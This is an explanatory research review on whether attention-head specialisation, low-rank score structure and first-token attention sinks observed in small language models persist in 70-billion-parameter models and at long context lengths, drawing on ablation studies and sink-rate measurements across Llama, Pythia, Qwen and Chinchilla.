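# Does attention structure found in small language models persist at 70 billion parameters and at long context lengths?

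## What is being asked, and what attention is

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all such models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update that list in a series of layers. Attention is the step in each layer where a token draws information from the tokens before it. Each layer has many attention heads, which perform this step in parallel. Researchers who have studied small models, with about a billion parameters (trained numbers) or fewer, report regular structure in attention. Some heads do one recognisable job, the scores with which a head ranks earlier tokens use few of the available dimensions, and the patterns in those scores spread over many positions in the text. It is an open question whether the same holds in a model of 70 billion parameters that reads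 32,000 to 128,000 tokens at once.

The question in this form comes from *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026), which surveyed sixteen models of up to 7 billion parameters on contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. Lee warned that models of 70 billion parameters and above "may exhibit different conditioning or attention specialization", where conditioning means how evenly a head's keys use their dimensions. The paper lists both these larger models and contexts of 32K to 128K tokens as open problems. The models would be at least ten times as large as the largest surveyed, and the contexts 32 to 128 times as long. Some of the survey's results follow from algebra and hold for any weights and any text, so only the measured results might change at these scales.

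### One attention head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer and defined the kind of attention that most language models still use. Each attention head multiplies a token's vector, which is a list of numbers, by three trained matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head matches queries against keys, and the values carry the content that moves from one token to another.

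In this invented example, an attention head processes the three tokens "the cat sat". Its queries and keys have four entries each, so the head dimension d_h is 4. The query for "sat" is (2, 0, 2, 0). The head takes the dot product of this query with every key (multiplying entry by entry, then adding) and divides each dot product by √d_h, which is 2. The results are the attention scores, which much of the literature calls logits. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

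| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | e^score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0, 1) |
| sat | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The head's output for "sat" is the weighted average of the three values, about (0.33, 0.76). Two thirds of it comes from "cat".

Scores and weights can behave differently. If the score of "cat" rose from 2 to 4, its weight would rise from 0.665 to 0.936, because softmax exaggerates differences at the top. Adding 100 to all three scores, however, would not change any weight. The weights depend only on the differences between scores within a row, which is why Lee and others subtract each row's mean before studying the scores. A finding about scores therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to weights.

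Dividing by √d_h keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the query and key vectors. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_h. Vaswani and colleagues scaled the dot products down because they suspected that large ones would push softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal. They also ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with dimension 64, and combined the outputs through one more matrix. They reasoned that a single head has to average everything into one pattern, while several can attend to different positions for different purposes.

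A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to that token. Causal masking blocks access by setting every score for a later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weights for those positions zero. In "the cat", "cat" can attend to "the" and to itself, but "the" can attend only to itself.

### What modern models add

A plain dot product does not depend on word order, so most current models add position information through rotary position encoding. This method splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. A query at position 10 and a key at position 7 differ by three steps of rotation, as do a query at 1,010 and a key at 1,007, so the score depends on the distance between tokens and not on their absolute positions. Rotation also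 leaves the length of a vector unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out, so any statistic computed from key lengths is the same with or without it. The pairs rotate at different speeds. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind found that the model Gemma 7B mostly uses the slowest pairs, which they suspect carry meaning, but relies on the fastest pairs in heads that track position.

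When a model generates text, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change from one step to the next, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. This cache becomes very large at long contexts. Grouped-query attention, introduced in *GQA* (2023), shrinks it by having several query heads share one key head and one value head. In *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues describe this design as nearly ubiquitous in recent open models. They give the size of the cache in each layer as 2 × tokens × key-value heads × head dimension. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the cache holds about 21 billion numbers across all layers at 131,072 tokens, or 43 gigabytes at two bytes each. It would be eight times as large if every query head had its own keys and values.

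The design also makes it harder to count heads. Query heads in the same group have different queries but identical keys, so a measurement on keys alone gives one value per group, while a measurement on scores gives one per query head.

A head's scores on a text of L tokens form a table with L rows, one for each query, and L columns, one for each key. The singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of components. Each component is a pattern over the rows multiplied by a pattern over the columns and by a number called the singular value, which measures the component's strength. The patterns, called singular vectors, all have length one. The row patterns are perpendicular to one another, as are the column patterns. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries, so each component accounts for a definite share of that sum, which researchers loosely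 call its share of the variance. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 0, the first component accounts for 9/10 of the sum. The effective rank at 90%, which is the number of components needed to reach that share, is then 1, even though two components are nonzero.

The column patterns also show which tokens a component involves. The pattern (0, 1, 0) has all its weight on the second token, while (0.71, −0.71, 0) has weights of equal size and opposite sign on the first two.

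### What grows between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the dimensions of the three larger models below, and *Keyless Attention* (2026) gives those of Llama 3.2 1B. Each total is the number of layers multiplied by the number of query heads per layer.

| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Query heads in total | Head dimension |
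|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 8 | 512 | 64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 8 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 64 | 8 | 5,120 | 128 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 128 | 8 | 16,128 | 128 |

Head dimension was already 64 in 2017, then doubled to 128 and stopped growing. Developers, including Meta, make models bigger by adding layers and heads. For example, *CompKV* (2026), a paper on shrinking the key-value cache, lists a head dimension of 128 for both the 8-billion and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models from Alibaba, while the total number of query heads rises from 1,152 to 4,096.

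A single head in the 70B model is thus the same size as one in the 8B model. That makes a head-by-head comparison fair and gives some reason to expect similar results, but doesn't guarantee them, because the head's inputs come from a much wider and deeper network. The 70B model also has many more heads. One per cent of the heads is five in Llama 3.2 1B and fifty-one in the 70B model. Fifty-one heads are enough to affect how the model behaves but would hardly change an average, so the median could look the same at both sizes even if the larger model had a new kind of head.

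Even within one family, larger models also generally have more query heads sharing each key head. Four query heads share each key head in the 1B and 8B models, eight in the 70B and sixteen in the 405B.

### Three kinds of structure, and what it would mean for them to persist

The first regularity is specialisation, which means that some heads have one identifiable attention pattern. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), for example, tests for heads that attend to the previous token, the first token, the current token, a few recent tokens, an earlier copy of the current token, or the token that followed that earlier copy. Heads of the last kind are called induction heads, and they let a model continue a repeated phrase. The spectrum of a head is the list of its singular values, and the claim is that a few of these values hold most of the variance in the scores. *Compressible Softmax-Attended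 Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) reports this for five models. Delocalisation is the claim that the singular vectors spread their mass over many token positions.

"Persist" can mean at least three things here, and they differ a good deal in strength.

In the most demanding sense, structure persists if a quantity keeps the same value. One candidate, from Xu's work, is the share of all heads that fall into a known class, which was 17% to 19% in three models of 124 to 410 million parameters. Part of that consistency comes from the procedure, because Xu classified only the top-ranked heads (30 of 144, or 80 of 384), so the share could not have passed 21% in any of the three. A second method without this ceiling, which counts heads whose induction pattern stands out from chance, gave 18.1% and 18.5% for two Pythia models. But at around a billion parameters, the same method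 gave 25.8% for Pythia 1B, 4.7% for OLMo 1B and 27.3% for OLMoE, a model that activates one billion of its seven billion parameters at a time. Xu therefore limits the claim to models of one family and similar scale.

In a looser sense, structure persists if it changes with model size along a trend that smaller models already establish. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked attention to the previous token through the training of Pythia models from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each size. The larger models developed this attention earlier and faster, and reached a higher peak. If a 70B model continued the trend, the structure would persist in this sense even though the measured values had changed. But the share of attention on one token cannot exceed 100%, so the rise must slow at some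 point, and results from four small models are not enough to determine where.

In the weakest sense, a structure persists if the same qualitative pattern appears again. Induction heads meet this standard in every model Xu tested. In each of the three models near a billion parameters, removing a few of these heads nearly eliminated the ability to continue a repeated sequence, though OLMo 1B relied on two very sharp heads and Pythia 1B on six or more with mixed roles. Trott treats agreement in function alone as the minimum criterion for calling two mechanisms the same, and adds stricter criteria, such as appearing at the same depth or at the same point in training.

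None of the three senses requires the same head in the same place. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) raises the question of whether two teams using the same design and data would end up with the same heads. Xu trained a small, 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting points, and all six runs learned the same retrieval task, but with different heads. A type of head, or a distribution over heads, can still persist.

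### Why size and length need separate evidence

Changing a model's size means training a different model with new weights, but the context length can be changed by giving the same model a longer text. As the text grows from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens, a head's table of scores grows from about one million entries to 17 billion. The head's key vectors keep the same number of dimensions, while each row's weight is divided among many more tokens. Size and context length can be studied separately, since a large model can be given a short text and a small one such as Llama 3.2 1B accepts 131,072 tokens.

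Theory also treats model size and context length separately. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which attention can blend tokens together. In rank collapse, the representations of all tokens drift towards their average as layers are added. In representational collapse, the last two tokens of a text, if they are the same word, become harder to tell apart as the text before them grows. Barbero and colleagues prove that rank collapse implies representational collapse, but not the reverse. They also expect both larger models and models trained on longer contexts to place more attention on the first token, which limits the blending. If a 70B model at 128K tokens placed more attention there than a 1B model at 1,024, we could not tell from that comparison whether model size or context length was responsible.

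In practice, neither variable changes alone. Models that differ in size often differ in design too, and design may matter more. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) found that, across six models, the type of attention predicted the shape of a model's circuits (small groups of components that carry out a task together) more reliably than the number of parameters did. Grouped-query models, whose heads share keys, concentrated a task in one or two heads, while models with separate keys for every head spread it across more. Comparing an old small model without shared keys to a new large one with them would therefore mix the effects of size and design.

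Length has a similar complication, because a model's training determines the lengths it can handle. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on texts of up to 8,192 tokens for most of the run, then extended the window to 128K in six stages over roughly 800 billion more tokens. The recipe for the 8B and 70B models was similar. The finished model's weights have therefore already adapted to long texts, even when the input is only 1,024 tokens. Giving that model longer inputs measures only the effect of input length, so measuring the effect of long-context training requires comparing the weights from before and after the extension on the same text.

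## Specialised attention heads in small and large models

Of the three regularities, specialisation has the most direct evidence from models of 70 billion parameters. There is good evidence that the same types of head recur in larger models, including at 70B, but little evidence that specialised heads make up a constant share of all heads or sit in the same place in the network.

### How to recognise a specialised head

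Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and, some sentences later, "Ada" again, with each word a single token. At the second "Ada", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "Ada". An induction head attends to "Lovelace", the token that followed the first "Ada", and makes the model more likely to predict it again. The word "Lovelace" doesn't itself indicate that "Ada" came before it, so the induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. That head attends from each position to the token immediately before, so it adds information about "Ada" to the vector at "Lovelace". The induction head's query at the second "Ada" can then match the key at "Lovelace".

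To find such heads, Xu measures selectivity, which is the attention a head gives to the target position divided by the average attention it gives to other positions. Xu assigns each head to the class in which its selectivity is highest, provided that it is at least 30. Xu's formula sets the divisor at 1/(T − k) for a text of T tokens with k target positions, which would cap selectivity at 255 for one target among 256 tokens. But Xu reports values in the tens of thousands, so the divisor in practice must be the measured attention to the other positions, which can be close to zero.

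This threshold gets easier to pass as the text gets longer. To reach 30, a head needs about a tenth of its attention on the target at 256 tokens, but only about 0.02% at 131,072 tokens. A study that kept the same threshold at long contexts could report more specialised heads even if no head had become more focused.

An attention pattern also doesn't prove that the model relies on the head. Researchers test this by ablation, which usually means setting a head's output to zero and measuring how much worse the model does. Removing any heads can make a model worse, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random heads, preferably from the same layers. When Xu removed six top-ranked heads from a model of 124 million parameters, its accuracy at continuing a repeated pair of tokens fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing random heads from the same layers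 lowered it to 10.6%, so over a third of the drop could have come from removing any heads in those layers. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) makes a similar comparison in models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, between removing the 2% of heads in each layer that score highest for copying and removing an equal number of random heads.

Removing a single random set of heads can also give a misleading result. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, while removing each of eight other random sets gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.3%. Xu could not find the cause.

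### Xu's three-step recipe

Xu's recipe ranks all heads, screens them for known patterns, and then ablates the ones that pass. The ranking needs no task labels. It collects a head's output at one position in each of many texts, which gives a table with one row per text and one column per dimension of the head. If p_i is the share of the table's variance in component i, the participation ratio is

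exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

The ratio is 1 if the output points in the same direction in every text, and 4 if the variance spreads evenly over four directions. If two directions hold 90% and 10% of the variance, the ratio is 1.38. A head scores near 1 if it always attends to the same default position, and higher if its target depends on the text. Xu adds up the excess over 1 across all of training, so heads whose ratio stays high rank first.

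The most thorough test used a model with 51 million parameters and 128 heads. Xu trained it on simple stories, some of which contained a secret code and, later, a question whose answer was the code. In one training run, the participation ratio of four heads in the first layer rose from about 2 to more than 20 as the model learned to answer. Removing these four heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from the same layer left it at 85%. Removing only the most important of the four left accuracy at 60%, so the ability was spread across several heads. When the model processed the question, each of the four gave the code's position 42 to 95 times as much attention as an average position.

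In larger models, the large percentage drops are based on few correct answers. OLMo 1B correctly continued 20 (1%) of Xu's 2,000 artificial sequences before any ablation, but only one after Xu removed its three induction heads. In OLMoE, removing four induction heads lowered accuracy from 4.8% to zero, but removing random heads from the same layers also lowered it, to 1.3%. Ordinary web text gives stronger evidence, because removing OLMoE's induction heads reduced accuracy there 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

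Xu also removed the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads from each of the three models with about a billion parameters. Accuracy at continuing repeated sequences fell to 0.3% or less in all three, as expected if induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

### Is the share of specialised heads constant?

Xu's figure of 17% to 19% comes from classifying only the top-ranked fifth of heads in three models. In Pythia 410M, a known class fits 27 of the top 30 heads, 45 of the top 50 and 65 of the top 80. These are 7%, 12% and 17% of all 384 heads, so the share was still rising at the cutoff. Xu also notes that at least 70% of this model's heads qualify as first-token heads, one of the six classes, under the same threshold, so classifying every head would put the share at 70% or more.

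Xu's second count gave a similar share in two Pythia models, but it doesn't confirm the first because it measures something else. It includes every head whose induction selectivity exceeds 99% of the values Xu obtained for random positions, and it ignores the other five classes. There is no reason to expect the number of heads with a trace of the induction pattern to equal the number with a strong pattern of any class. The wide spread of results near a billion parameters suggests that the agreement was a coincidence.

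Xu also concludes that the number of clear induction heads, those with a selectivity of at least 50, stays small as models grow. There are 11 among 384 heads in Pythia 410M, 3 among 128 in Pythia 1B, 3 among 256 in OLMo 1B and 4 among 256 in OLMoE. But none of these models has more than 384 heads, and Pythia 1B has fewer than Pythia 410M, so the data can hardly distinguish a constant number from a constant share. Data from a 70B model with 5,120 heads could, because the model should have roughly 3 to 11 clear induction heads if the number is constant and roughly 50 to 150 if the share stays between 1% and 3%.

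### Location varies between training runs

In one of Xu's six runs of the 51-million-parameter model, the top-ranked heads were in the first layer, and in the other five they were in the last three layers. Xu took the four top heads from the first-layer run and removed the heads with the same numbers from another run's model. Accuracy fell from 53% to 25%, about as far as when Xu removed that model's own top heads. Xu's inference that both models rely on those four heads is doubtful, because a head's number has no meaning across runs and the only random control removed heads from the last two layers. Removing any four heads from the first layer might have done the same damage.

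*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* measures this variation more systematically, across 26 model designs with 7 to 124 million parameters. The study retrained the smaller designs 50 times each and the largest five times. For each head in one run, it found the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of another run, with identical weights scoring 1. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When matches could come from any layer, most heads still matched one at a similar depth, though heads in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

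Small models do not reproduce the exact positions of specialised heads, but they roughly reproduce their depth. The middle layers matter most for a 70B model, which has 80 layers instead of eight or twelve. If instability keeps growing with depth, two 70B models with the same design and data could differ a good deal in those layers. Training choices can reduce the variation. AdamW, an optimiser that limits the growth of weights, made heads more alike across runs and barely changed how well the models predicted text. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. This is a reason for caution in long-context studies, although 50 tokens is far too short to predict what happens at 32K.

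Within a single training run, the same heads can keep the same function. Xu continued training the 124-million-parameter model on a second collection of web text, and the same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after. This is a weak test because the two collections were similar and the extra training was short.

Theory gives a reason for the location of a specialised head to be arbitrary. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a single layer whose heads must find the one relevant token in a sequence of noise. That token carries a signal made from a few hidden directions. All heads first move together towards the average signal, which takes a number of examples proportional to D, the dimension of a token's vector. Only after on the order of D log D examples do they separate and align with different directions. The heads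 start out interchangeable, so small random differences at the start and noise during training determine which head takes which direction.

In the same analysis, some heads remain redundant and add noise to the output under ordinary softmax. The data it uses contain a fixed number of directions worth learning, so adding heads beyond that number should lower the specialised share. Real text is far richer, and a larger model may learn more from it. The theory therefore explains why heads specialise in stages and in unpredictable places, but it can't predict what share of heads specialise at 70B.

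### The Chinchilla study

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, examined individual heads among the 5,120 in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, to study how it gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Smaller models in the same family could not do this. On a standard test with four options, the 1B and 7B models chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, compared with 68% for Chinchilla.

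Lieberum and colleagues first calculated how much each attention head and each MLP (the part of a layer that processes every token separately) directly raised the score of the correct letter. Just 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. As a check, the researchers ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs from another question. The model then usually gave the letter that was correct for the other question.

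The heads fell into four groups, with blurred boundaries. Correct-letter heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer. Uniform heads attend about equally to all the labels, and single-letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter. Amplification heads occur late in the network and seem to strengthen information already there. Earlier in the process, other heads move information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct-letter heads use it to form their queries.

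To simplify the correct-letter heads, the researchers then subtracted the average query and key, and found that three dimensions held roughly 65% to 80% of the remaining variance. The heads worked as well as before when their queries and keys were limited to these three dimensions. The keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and each query pointed towards the corner of the right answer. Four evenly spaced points need exactly three dimensions, so the small number of dimensions partly reflects the test's four options. It isn't evidence that these heads use only three dimensions on ordinary text.

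Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list. Changing the punctuation between options or dropping the introductory sentence made little difference, which fits that guess. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1 to 4, the model did poorly and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The description "attends to the correct letter" was accurate for the original test but only partly accurate outside it.

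Researchers can find heads with recognisable functions in the 70B Chinchilla model, and a few of them, 0.6% of all its heads, can account for much of its performance on a task. This doesn't show that the types known from small models persist, because these heads serve a skill that the 7B model lacks. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the 7B model lacks it because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, so the skill may not require a large model.

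### Induction heads at 70 billion parameters

*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested previous-token and induction heads directly in seven models, including Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Each prompt contained eight labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new case to label. The researchers ranked all heads by how strongly they showed either pattern and removed the top 10%, which is 512 heads in a 70B model.

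| Heads removed from Llama 2 70B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.6% |
| Random heads | 79.1% |
| Top previous-token heads | 33.1% |
| Top induction heads | 2.5% |

Without the top induction heads, the model did about as badly as it does with no examples. In all the models, including Llama 3 70B, previous-token heads helped the model tell cases apart, and induction heads turned that distinction into the right label.

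The evidence is stronger for induction heads than for previous-token heads. Removing induction heads had almost no effect on prompts without examples, where there is nothing to copy, so the damage was specific to copying. Removing previous-token heads reduced performance on prompts both with and without examples. These heads cluster in early layers, while the random heads could come from any layer, so some of the harm may come from disrupting early layers in general. Because the study used a fixed cutoff of 10%, it cannot show how many heads are specialised. The researchers also compressed the 70B models to 4 bits per weight, which may have altered some heads slightly.

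Yang, Cho and colleagues scored each head by its attention from the end of the prompt to the labels of the examples. This test is looser than the usual one, which uses repeated random tokens, so some of the heads they count as induction heads may do something more abstract.

Llama 3 70B does contain such heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested the model by showing it patterns of arbitrary words, such as "lamp fork lamp", and asking it to complete a new one of the same form. It succeeded 95% of the time after two examples. The paper traces this ability to three groups of heads. Heads in early layers mark each word's role in the pattern, heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later heads fetch the word that fills it. Removing the most important heads in any group quickly drove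 the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the least important heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost all of them were gone.

The middle group, which they call symbolic induction heads, attends mainly to the last item of each example. In a labelled example, that item is the label, so Yang, Cho and colleagues' score would probably count many of these heads as induction heads. Yet across all heads in Llama 3 70B, the symbolic induction score correlated only weakly with the usual induction score (0.13) and much more strongly with a score for function-vector heads (0.82). A function-vector head produces a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate, and adding this summary to a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples.

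Function-vector heads also seem to matter more, relative to induction heads, for learning from examples as models grow. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found this by removing each type of head from a series of models. Induction scores were similar across model sizes, so a survey of attention patterns alone would have missed the decline in induction heads' contribution to the task.

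The same types of head also appear in models of intermediate size on more complex tasks. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined sums in which every answer is one too high, so the model has to infer the extra step from the examples. It found the same three groups of heads in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 7B, including previous-token heads and heads that carry over the "add one" rule. In Llama 2 7B, the previous-token heads for this task were in layers 27 to 30 of 32, although Yang, Cho and colleagues describe such heads as concentrated in early layers. The depth at which researchers usually find a type of head therefore depends on the task they use.

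### Do larger models spread a task over more heads?

A type of head could persist while its function spreads over so many heads that removing any one has little effect. *Architecture, Not Scale* tested this by removing heads one after another until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. It tested Pythia models, which have separate keys and values for every head, and Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were identifying who receives an object in a sentence, continuing a repeated sequence and recalling facts that every model in the family had learned.

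| Model | Recipient | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The counts differ widely between the two families, but they are not directly comparable. Removing a key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables every query head that shares it, which is six or seven in these models. In the recipient task, the five most important heads in each Qwen2.5 model all belong to one such group, so the single removal in the table probably disabled the whole group. If the same applies to repeated sequences, six removals in the 7B model could have disabled up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 in Pythia 6.9B.

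For recipients and facts, the critical heads in the two larger Qwen2.5 models are in the first layer. Everything later in the network depends on that layer's output, so removing these heads may damage the model's general ability to process text. In Xu's small model, removing all 16 first-layer heads raised prediction error on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96. *Architecture, Not Scale* cannot rule out general damage as the explanation for its results, because its control was a random head from a middle layer. Other first-layer heads would have made a better comparison. The paper acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training method.

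Induction looks less concentrated in other grouped-query models. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) removed between 1 and 300 induction heads from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, starting with the strongest. Removing more heads changed the probability of the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token fairly gradually. The measure differs from the one in the table, but sharing keys does not seem to be enough to concentrate induction in a handful of heads.

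Many heads may take part in induction while relying on the same few dimensions of the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used the weights of seven models to work out which components can pass information to one another through this stream. In six models, from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, deleting two dimensions of the stream destroyed 82% to 96% of the ability to continue repeated sequences. The largest was Pythia 6.9B, the model in which *Architecture, Not Scale* had to remove 28 heads.

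To separate the effect of grouped-query attention from that of size, researchers would need to compare models trained on the same data with the same method, some with shared keys and some without. Anyone counting specialised heads at 70B should also state whether they are counting query heads or key-value heads.

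## Heads that attend to the first token, from 120 million to 405 billion parameters

Heads that attend mainly to the first token are the only specialised heads that researchers have counted in the same way at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The first token is often a marker that only indicates the start of a text. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink on the first token rises with model size. But training choices can change that share as much as size does, and some recent designs almost eliminate the pattern.

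### The sink rate

The usual measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, they average the attention weight that the tokens of a text give to the first token:

α = (1/T) Σ A(i, 1),

where T is the number of tokens and A(i, 1) is the weight from token i to token 1. The head has a sink if α exceeds a threshold, and the sink rate is the share of all heads that have one. Gu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would score only 0.07 at that length.

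At this threshold, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B had sinks, which leaves larger models almost no room to score higher. The rate was still 91% on random tokens, so sinks hardly depend on the text making sense. It fell to zero when the text was a single token repeated 64 times, because every position then has the same internal vector and nothing distinguishes the first position from the rest.

### Sink rates in Llama 3.1

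Barbero and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.8 to compare the three Llama 3.1 models. The last two columns follow from their figures.

| Model | Heads | Sink rate | Heads below the threshold | Below the threshold, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% | about 550 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% | about 1,360 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% | about 3,500 | 28 |

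The share of heads without a strong sink falls from 54% to 22%, while their number rises more than sixfold. A layer of the 70B model has twice as many heads as a layer of the 8B model, but the same number without a strong sink. If most other specialised heads are among those without a strong sink, they could make up a smaller share of the 70B model's heads without being fewer per layer.

According to the study's introduction, almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model goes to the first token, but the 78% in the table is a share of heads. If 78% of heads each give the first token more than 80% of their attention, the average over all heads could be from 63% to 96%.

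The figures come from the first 64 tokens of 170 texts, which include a biomedical abstract, an email and a chat log. A context of 128K tokens is 2,048 times as long, so the study provides evidence about model size but not about long inputs. It is a better comparison of sizes than most because the three models have the same head dimension and similar training, but three models are too few to separate the effects of depth, number of heads and key sharing.

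The trend is weaker in other families. Gu and colleagues compared GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and found that sinks became clearly more common with size only in Pythia, whose smallest model (14 million parameters) already had them. In Llama 2, the sink rate was 92.5% at 7B and 91.7% at 13B. These results use the 0.3 threshold, so they could have missed an increase in sink strength in the Llama models.

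Controlled training runs show that many other factors affect the rate. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7B models from scratch, changing one setting at a time. They used the 0.3 threshold on 64 tokens, but counted a sink at any position in the first half of the text. Their standard model had a rate of 46.0%.

- Doubling the training data raised the rate to 63.3%.
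- Different learning rates gave between 18.6% and 51.5%.
- Cutting the number of heads per layer from 32 to 8 lowered it to 37.1%.
- Cutting the head dimension from 128 to 64 lowered it to 37.7%, and cutting it to 8 lowered it to 4.1%.

Head dimension is the same across the Llama 3.1 models, so it can't explain the rise within that family, but it could affect a comparison with Llama 3.2 1B, whose heads are half as large. The way developers pack documents into training sequences also matters. In models of about 120 million parameters, Barbero and colleagues got rates from 28% to 91% depending on whether a marker always came first and whether tokens could attend to other documents in the same sequence. A difference between two model families could therefore come from the training recipe alone.

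### Do sinks prevent too much mixing?

Barbero and colleagues explain sinks as a way to limit mixing between tokens, which can make them hard to tell apart in deep models and long texts. The first token can attend only to itself, so it contains no information about the rest of the text. A head that attends to it passes on almost nothing.

Their mathematical argument is an upper bound on how much a small change to one token can affect a later token after all the layers. The change can take many routes, because in each layer it either stays at its current token or moves to a later one. Each route contributes a product with one factor per layer. That factor is the attention weight for the step, summed over heads, plus an extra term if the change stays at the same token, because a token keeps its own vector from layer to layer. The bound is the sum over all routes, multiplied by a constant raised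 to the power of the number of layers.

In a hypothetical model with two layers and one head per layer, a change to the second token can reach the third through attention in either the first or the second layer. If every token spreads its attention evenly, these routes contribute 0.44 and 0.50, for a total of 0.94. If the second and third tokens each give 90% of their attention to the first token and split the rest evenly, the total falls to 0.11.

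More layers, heads or tokens mean more routes or larger contributions, so Barbero and colleagues predict that sinks strengthen with model size and with training length. The Llama 3.1 results fit the first prediction. The bound doesn't prove either prediction, because the true effect of a change may be far below the bound. The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would change them.

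They tested the idea more directly on Gemma 7B by changing "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and tracking the effect on the other tokens. The effect stayed fairly contained when the text began with the marker, but spread much further when the marker, and with it the sink, was removed.

This test is limited because deleting the marker can damage a model in other ways. In one of the 120M models, which was trained with the marker always in first position, deleting it cut the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% but also raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, a level at which a model can barely predict text. If Gemma depends on its marker to a similar degree, some of the extra spreading may have come from general damage.

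*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving the sinks in place. It calculates how much a head's attention pattern, applied repeatedly, could temporarily amplify differences between tokens, and compares the result with a shuffled version of the same pattern. In GPT-2 and Pythia, 86% of heads amplified significantly less than their shuffled versions, as did 99.7% in Llama, and the strongest sinks were among the heads that amplified least. The damping was stronger at larger scale, though the three models also differ in design. These results support the claim that sinks limit how far a disturbance spreads, but not the claim that models learn them for that reason.

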